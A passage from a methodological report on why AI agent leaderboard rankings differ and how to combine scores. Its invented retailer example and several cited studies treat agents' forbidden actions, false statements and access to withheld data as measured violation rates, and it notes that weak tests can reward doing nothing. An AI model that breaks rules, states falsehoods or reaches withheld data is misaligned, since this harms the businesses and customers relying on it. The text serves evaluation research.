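Huang also calculates how far the task mix would have to shift before a lead disappears. In the refund example, A's lead disappears if 27 of every 100 tasks change from refunds to exchanges. If A were better on both types, no mix could put B ahead.

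### The scoring method

If two metrics use different scorers, the order can change because one scorer makes more mistakes on some agents than on others, as the automatic labels in AgentRewardBench may have done. Even a few faulty tests can change the order because neighbouring agents have such similar scores. *UTBoost* (2025) found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about 5% of the total, whose tests could accept an incorrect fix. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that weak tests made 24% of the top 50 positions on that leaderboard incorrect.

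In one evaluation, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, and in those cases doing nothing leaves the database in the correct state. A metric that required the agent to explain the refusal would reverse the order of the two agents, although it would still measure whether they had handled the request.

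Running the same judge again does not reveal a consistent preference for one agent's style, because the preference recurs each time. To detect it, the analyst has to score the same saved runs by a different method. A judge's random errors, however, can largely average out, as two studies show. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the main judge model scored the same answers ten times, and the top model stayed the same even though some individual verdicts changed. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), in which models build web applications, attributes between 73.5% and 92.5% of the variation in a model's scores to differences between the applications it built, and the rest to the judge.

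### The scaffold and the protocol

In Bjarnason and colleagues' results, one model's lead over another almost disappears in a different scaffold. In a minimal scaffold, Devstral-2 completed 63.5% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview completed 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, the scaffold in which DeepSWE's developers had trained it, the scores were 34.9% and 34.4%. If each model were run once in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE would score higher about 41% of the time. If a leaderboard measured success in the minimal scaffold and compliance in R2E-Gym, the difference in scaffold alone could change the ranking. Subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold would not solve this, because Liu and colleagues found that the better of two scaffolds for one model can be the worse one for another.

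Other parts of the protocol can matter as much. In Huang's data, o4-mini's success rate on the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench ranges from 42.1% to 98.9% across four ways of running the test.

The number of trials an agent must pass can also change which agent leads. The tau-bench leaderboard reports how often an agent completes a task in one trial and how often it does so in all four trials. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) found that in May 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 led on the one-trial score with 0.70, while Qwen3.5 led on the four-trial score with 0.56. Qwen3.5 was third on the one-trial score, but its four-trial score was only 12 points lower, compared with a drop of about 18 points for other agents.

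If an agent has a chance p of completing a task, its one-trial score is the average of p over all tasks, and its four-trial score, which requires success on all four trials, is the average of p⁴. An agent with a 70% chance on every task scores 0.70 on one trial and 0.24 on four. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 0.60 on both. The two agents swap ranks even though both metrics use the same check for success.

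Agents often complete a task in one run and fail it in another. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent completed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them every time.

Qwen's one-trial score must have been about 0.68, so Opus led by only about two points, and with a few hundred tasks that lead could be due to luck. Even a clear reversal would not prove that consistency is a separate trait. Mazaheri and Mazaheri note that turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.2's one-trial score on the retail tasks by 14 points and its four-trial score by 23, and conclude that reasoning improves consistency more than single attempts. But if an agent's chance of success rose from 66% to 80% on every task, its four-trial score would rise by 22 points, from 19% to 41%. The evidence for a separate trait would be better if agents that were unusually consistent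 for their success rate on one set of tasks were also unusually consistent on another.

### Whether a ranking predicts results on new tasks

A buyer who can't identify the cause of a reversal may still want to know whether a ranking will hold in use. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by IBM researchers, argues that leaderboards should be judged by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between agents' ranks on the tested tasks and their ranks on new ones. The case for this is that companies use agents on tasks the leaderboard doesn't contain, and an average over the tested tasks doesn't show whether a lead will carry over.

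They propose three tests. The mildest holds back some tasks at random. A harder one ranks agents on some types of industrial equipment, such as chillers, and checks the ranking on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewords requests, renames equipment or adds irrelevant details. A correlation describes a whole ranking, so they also suggest a score for each agent:

score = α × average result − β × variation in rank across the new conditions − γ × spread of results across tasks.

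The weights α, β and γ would come from data, but nobody has fitted them yet.

The paper states in advance what would refute its position, which requires, among other things, that the rank correlation between old and new tasks fall below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. That threshold does not correct for noise. If both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.80, even a perfect true correlation would appear as about 0.80, and the condition would seem to be met.

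The same problem affects the paper's main evidence, a 2025 competition in which teams built agents to help maintain industrial equipment. The rank correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 for planning, across 20 teams, and −0.13 for execution, across 13. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) concludes that public execution scores provide no information about hidden performance. The 95% interval for the execution correlation, about −0.64 to 0.45, is too wide to support that conclusion, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* accordingly treats the result as only suggestive.

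Each phase of the competition used 11 scenarios, so one scenario could move a score by nine points. Suppose the teams' true success rates averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Scores from 11 scenarios would then have a reliability of about 0.31, and two such scores would correlate at only about 0.31 even if they measured the same thing. The true differences may have been even smaller, because every team had to use the same underlying model. The hidden scenarios also involved new types of equipment, so the change in tasks may also have affected the rankings. The winner depended on the scoring formula too. When the organisers tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, the official winner stayed first in 44% of them.

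Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their claim about predictive validity at scale. All their evidence comes from one industrial benchmark and its extensions, and they have no data linking rankings to outcomes in real use, such as fewer incidents or false alarms.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company makes a change. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, or at 0.73 without the two changes at US banks. Claude Sonnet fell from second place to fifth, but the models in fourth to eighth place had almost the same score.

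As with a general factor, good prediction makes a ranking useful without showing that it reflects one trait.

### What stable and unstable ranks say about traits

Whether two rankings agree depends heavily on how much the agents differ overall. In the invented example below, an agent's score on each metric is its overall level plus an independent deviation with a standard deviation of 3 points. In the first two rows, the deviations are real strengths and weaknesses on separate traits, measured without noise. The last row has only one trait, and the deviations are noise.

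| What the metrics measure | Standard deviation of overall level | Correlation | Pairs in a different order | Pairs in a different order with four times the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two traits | 15 points | 0.96 | 9% | 9% |
| Two traits | 2 points | 0.31 | 40% | 40% |
| One trait, with noise | 2 points | 0.31 | 40% | 28% |

Stable ranks don't prove that there is only one trait, as the first row shows. The two traits are the same as in the second row, but the agents' overall levels differ so much that their specific strengths rarely change the order. A leaderboard that includes both old, weak agents and the latest ones could show this pattern. Among the few best agents, the same traits would put 40% of pairs in a different order.

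The last two rows show why unstable ranks don't prove that there are several traits. The two rows have identical correlations, so an analyst would need more tasks to tell them apart.

Real leaderboards show the same effect of range. Liu and colleagues calculated KR-20, a measure of how consistently different tasks distinguish better agents from worse ones. On SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, KR-20 was 0.994 for all 134 agents but 0.475 for the top ten. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the models tested on one benchmark had similar abilities, and their scores on it correlated at only 0.21 with their estimated general capability.

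A high correlation with an overall score can also hide a weak correlation with one of its components. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives results for 13 agents on the 26 airline tasks that remained after faulty ones were removed. The agents' accuracy ranges from 32.1% to 83.1% and has a rank correlation of about 0.93 with an overall reliability score. But accuracy correlates at only about 0.31 with outcome consistency, one component of that score.

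For the retailer, a reversal between success and compliance would be evidence of separate traits only if it passed every check in the table below. The pattern across all thirty models matters more than any single pair, because some reversals among the 435 pairs will pass the checks by chance.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Calculate an interval for each lead, then add tasks or runs | At least one lead is within its margin of error, and reversals become rarer with more data |
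| Task mix | Compare both metrics on the same mix, then vary the mix | The reversal disappears on a common mix, or the agents lead on different types of task |
| Scoring method | Score the same saved runs by a second method, with human checks for each agent | The order changes with the scorer, and error rates differ between agents |
| Scaffold or protocol | Rerun the same models and tasks with another scaffold, budget or number of trials | The order changes although the tasks and the scorer stay the same |
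| Different traits | Add a second measure of each trait and test new tasks | The reversal persists, and measures of the same trait agree with each other better than with measures of the other trait |

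## Choosing between one score, several scores and a pass condition

After working out why two rankings differ, an analyst still has to decide what to report. The furniture retailer could publish a weighted average of its trait scores, set a pass condition (a gate), list the agents that no other agent beats on everything (the Pareto frontier), or report each score separately (a profile). The invented example below has four agents. Efficiency is 1 minus the cost per task in dollars, and integrity is the share of episodes without a broken rule or false statement.

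| Agent | Success | Cost per task | Efficiency | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.88 | $0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| G | 0.78 | $0.60 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| H | 0.70 | $0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| J | 0.74 | $0.70 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

The recommended agent depends on the format.

| Format | Rule | Recommended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 60% success, 20% efficiency, 20% integrity | F |
| Weighted average | Equal weights | H |
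| Gate | Integrity of at least 0.90, then the highest success | G |
| Pareto frontier | Remove any agent that another beats on all three traits | F, G and H, with no winner |
| Profile | The buyer compares separate scores, including each kind of violation | Depends on the buyer, and can be J |

### Weighted averages

With the first set of weights, F scores 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.81 and H scores 0.78. F comes first because its success rate makes up for breaking a rule or saying something false in 30% of episodes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that every weighted average with positive weights allows this. If integrity has a weight of 0.2, an agent that commits a violation in every episode but is otherwise perfect scores 0.80, which beats an agent with 0.75 on everything.

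Weights are easier to defend if they come from money. Suppose a completed task is worth $5 to the retailer and a violation costs it c dollars. An agent's value per task is then

value = 5 × success − cost − c × violation rate.

F is the best buy if a violation costs less than about $3.08, and G is the best buy if it costs more. People can still disagree about c, but the retailer can estimate it.

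A geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so a score near zero pulls down the whole result. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use tokens, calculates both kinds of mean. If an organisation ranks much lower on the geometric mean, its stronger scores were offsetting a weak one in the arithmetic mean. But the geometric mean also depends heavily on how each metric is scaled. The index gives the worst organisation on a metric a zero, then replaces it with 10⁻⁹ so that the product isn't zero. With three equally weighted metrics, that organisation's geometric mean can't exceed 0.001, even if it was only slightly worse than the others.

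In the retailer's table, the geometric mean gives the same order as the arithmetic mean for both sets of weights. F's integrity score of 0.70 is a serious problem for a shop, but it is too far from zero to lower F's geometric mean much.

### Gates

The gate excludes F, and G completes the most tasks of the three remaining agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for a similar reason and treats it as a hard constraint instead. An agent may behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm the other 1%, and an average would obscure that harm.

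A gate can also apply to each episode, as in Cao and colleagues' gated results on tau-bench. In a manufacturing task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the agent gets no credit for a part's shape unless its cutting path passes a check for collisions and gouges. With this kind of gate, an agent earns nothing for a job it did by breaking a rule, but it can still make up for violations by succeeding in other episodes. If success and compliance are independent, an agent with 95% success and 85% compliance has a gated success rate of 81%, which is higher than the 79% of an agent with 80% success and 99% compliance. Ruling this out requires a minimum compliance rate for the agent as a whole.

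A minimum like this is sensitive to noise. If the integrity scores in the table came from 200 independent episodes per agent, H's score of 0.91 would have a 95% interval from about 0.86 to 0.94, so H might fall below the minimum on a second test. The retailer could require the whole interval to be above 0.90, in which case only G would pass.

Some scoring systems combine a pass condition with an average. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) calculates a geometric mean, then applies separate rules that can block an agent's release even if the mean is high. AgentPex, a tool described in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), caps each run's weighted average at the lowest score on any critical check. If the retailer capped its first weighted average at each agent's integrity score, F's score would fall from 0.81 to 0.70 and H would lead.

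### Pareto frontiers

J is not on the frontier because G completes more tasks, costs less and has higher integrity. The other three remain, since each is better than the others on at least one trait. This format needs no weights, but it leaves the final choice to the buyer.

Papers define the frontier differently. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) removes a model only if another has a higher true score on every objective. The more common definition also removes a model that ties with another on some objectives and scores lower on the rest. *AI Agents That Matter* requires the frontier to be convex, which excludes an agent if a mixture of two others would be both cheaper and more accurate. A buyer who can split tasks between those two has little use for the excluded agent.

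A frontier can also include choices that no weighted average would rank first. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) assigns models to different roles in a workflow and compares quality with cost. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that draw on several documents, a weighted average could select only 6 of the 15 assignments on the frontier, but the loss was small because those six covered almost the same range of trade-offs as all 15.

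The number of agents on the frontier depends on how closely the traits are related. If all the measures reflected one trait without noise, a single agent would beat the others on every measure. If thirty agents' scores on different measures were unrelated, about four agents would be on the frontier with two measures, nine with three and 23 with six. The frontier of a leaderboard with many noisy columns may therefore exclude hardly any agents. Shan and colleagues estimate the frontier, and collect more comparisons for models whose place on it is still unclear.

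### Profiles

J becomes a reasonable choice once the retailer counts each kind of violation separately. Suppose G takes a forbidden action in 3% of episodes and makes a false statement in 1%, while J's rates are 1% and 6%. If the retailer's software catches false statements before customers see them, only the forbidden actions matter. With a completed task still worth $5, J is the better choice if a forbidden action costs more than $15. But in 200 episodes, 3% and 1% are six cases versus two, and chance could easily explain that difference.

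An average score can hide an agent's strengths. In *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw had the lowest overall score of three agents tested on 62 tasks (77.0, compared with 82.9 for Codex) but the highest efficiency score (4.48 out of 5, compared with 4.14 for Codex).

A leaderboard can use several formats together. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, where language models play ten games against each other. Game Arena gives each model an overall rating with an interval, plots ratings against cost to show the frontier, and adds a profile of six skills, such as planning and social reasoning. The profile combines the models' results with 15 researchers' ratings of how much each game demands each skill. Because all six skill scores draw on the same ten games, correlations between them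 are weak evidence that the skills themselves are related.

### Whether a separate score is worth reporting

Educational testers face a similar choice when they decide whether to report subscores, which are scores for parts of a test. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, give two reasons to leave one out: it may be too unreliable to believe, or it may add nothing to the total. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a test that covers both. A subscore has added value if

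reliability of subscore > (true correlation with total)² × reliability of total.

The left side is the share of the variation in agents' true integrity that the integrity score predicts, and the right side is the share that the total predicts.

Suppose the retailer's integrity score has a reliability of 0.70 and its total has a reliability of 0.95.

| True correlation between integrity and the total | Threshold | Result |
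|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80² × 0.95 = 0.61 | Report integrity separately |
| 0.90 | 0.90² × 0.95 = 0.77 | The total predicts integrity better than the integrity score does |

A total score can predict integrity better than a direct measure of it. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) shows how this happens with a test for prospective teachers. Scores on ten science questions correlated at 0.42 with scores on ten similar science questions, but at 0.50 with a total for 20 questions in mathematics and science, because the total was less noisy, though less specific. The module also cites a survey of 25 tests in use, 16 of which had no subscore with added value. As a rough guide, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a true correlation with other subscores below about 0.85 to add value.

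The integrity score adds value only if its true correlation with the total is below about 0.86, and thirty models are too few to show whether the retailer's is. If the true correlation is 0.80, the observed one will be about 0.65, and its corrected 95% interval will run from about 0.47 to just above 1. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to test the comparison for significance, so that an analyst doesn't mistake a chance difference for added value.

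A failed test may only mean that the retailer needs more integrity tasks. Doubling their number would raise the reliability from 0.70 to about 0.82, above even the higher threshold. Sinharay and colleagues also suggest combining a subscore with the total for a more precise estimate. But an agent could then get a higher integrity score partly because it completes many tasks, which is hard to justify in a report on broken rules.

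The retailer may need to publish violations even if integrity fails the test. Haberman's test concerns how well a score predicts differences between agents, not how much those differences matter or how common violations are. Suppose the total predicts integrity perfectly, and violation rates range from 20% for the worst agent to 5% for the best. A separate integrity score would add nothing to the ranking, but a company that used the best agent for 100,000 conversations would still have about 5,000 with violations. The retailer also treats integrity as formative, a record of what went wrong, which a prediction can't replace.

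### When the ranking hardly depends on the formula

Weights matter less if different formulas produce the same ranking. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, tested this on a benchmark of 97 industrial quality-control tasks, published in October 2026. In each task, the agent has to decide whether its results so far justify the next analysis. For example, if inspectors disagree about which circuit boards are faulty, the agent shouldn't use their records to estimate the fault rate. The score is

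R = H × (1 − U) × I.

H is the harmonic mean of four competence scores: whether the agent ran the required analyses, avoided unnecessary ones, got the numbers right and chose the right next steps. U is a penalty for misusing statistical methods. I is an integrity gate, which is 0 if the agent accessed withheld data and 1 otherwise.

Peng and colleagues re-ranked 13 models using 11 other formulas. Ten gave the same top three models and rankings that correlated with the published one at 0.98 or more. The eleventh, which counted only the decisions about what to do next, kept two of the top three and had a correlation of 0.90.

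This stability could mean that the components reflect one trait, but a simpler explanation for the misuse and integrity terms is that agents differed too little on them to affect the rankings. No agent accessed withheld data in any reported run, so the integrity gate was always 1 and removing it could not change the rankings. Misuse was above zero in only 19% of trials and averaged 0.023. The ten formulas that agreed most closely also use the same four competence scores, so their rankings were likely to be similar.

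The results for individual decisions suggest that competence and restraint are at least partly separate. When the evidence called for stopping or changing course, the models did so only 10% to 25% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna, which ranked eighth overall, did best, but it got only one more of the 52 decisions right than GPT-6 Astra. Across the 13 models, accuracy on these decisions has a rank correlation of about 0.63 with the overall score, or 0.39 without the two lowest-scoring models.

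Peng and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the instructions to tell agents that stopping for a good reason would count as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% when it should have stopped or changed course, and fell from 82% to 67% when it should have continued. Its overall score rose only from 0.66 to 0.72, so that score alone would not show these large, opposite changes.

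### What a leaderboard should publish

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues propose that leaderboards require the raw logs of agents' actions, the variation between runs, a description of each agent's design and at least one check that doesn't rely on a judge model. They suggest twelve dimensions for evaluating agents, but say they haven't tested whether these are independent. Other researchers could test this if leaderboards published the necessary data.

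Average scores are not enough for that, and best-run scores are worse because they overstate an agent's usual accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues' tables for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard give the accuracy of each agent's best run. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.7 points above the agent's mean score.

If a leaderboard publishes everything, developers can train models on its tasks and transcripts. The leaderboard can reduce this risk by publishing results under coded task names and giving the transcripts only to outside auditors.

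| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| The intended claim, and the date when the organisers chose the weights and pass conditions | Check whether the organisers chose the rules after seeing the scores |
| The result of every run on every task, including failures, timeouts and exclusions | Estimate noise, compare agents task by task and change the denominator |
| The base model, scaffold, settings, budget and software versions for each row | Separate models from scaffolds and avoid counting variants as independent |
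| The type of each task | Recalculate scores for a different mix of tasks |
| Input, cached and output tokens, tool calls, time and prices | Compare efficiency measures and apply other prices |
| Each kind of violation, with the number of opportunities to commit it | Distinguish rule-following from inaction and test whether integrity is one trait |
| At least two measures of each trait, scored by different methods | Build a multitrait-multimethod matrix and run a factor analysis |
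| Transcripts and action logs, at least for auditors | Rescore the same runs by another method |
| The scoring code, the judge model and its prompt, and human labels for some runs of every agent | Check whether scoring errors favour particular agents |
| Separate scores with intervals, alongside any combined score | Apply other weights or gates, find the Pareto frontier and run Haberman's test |
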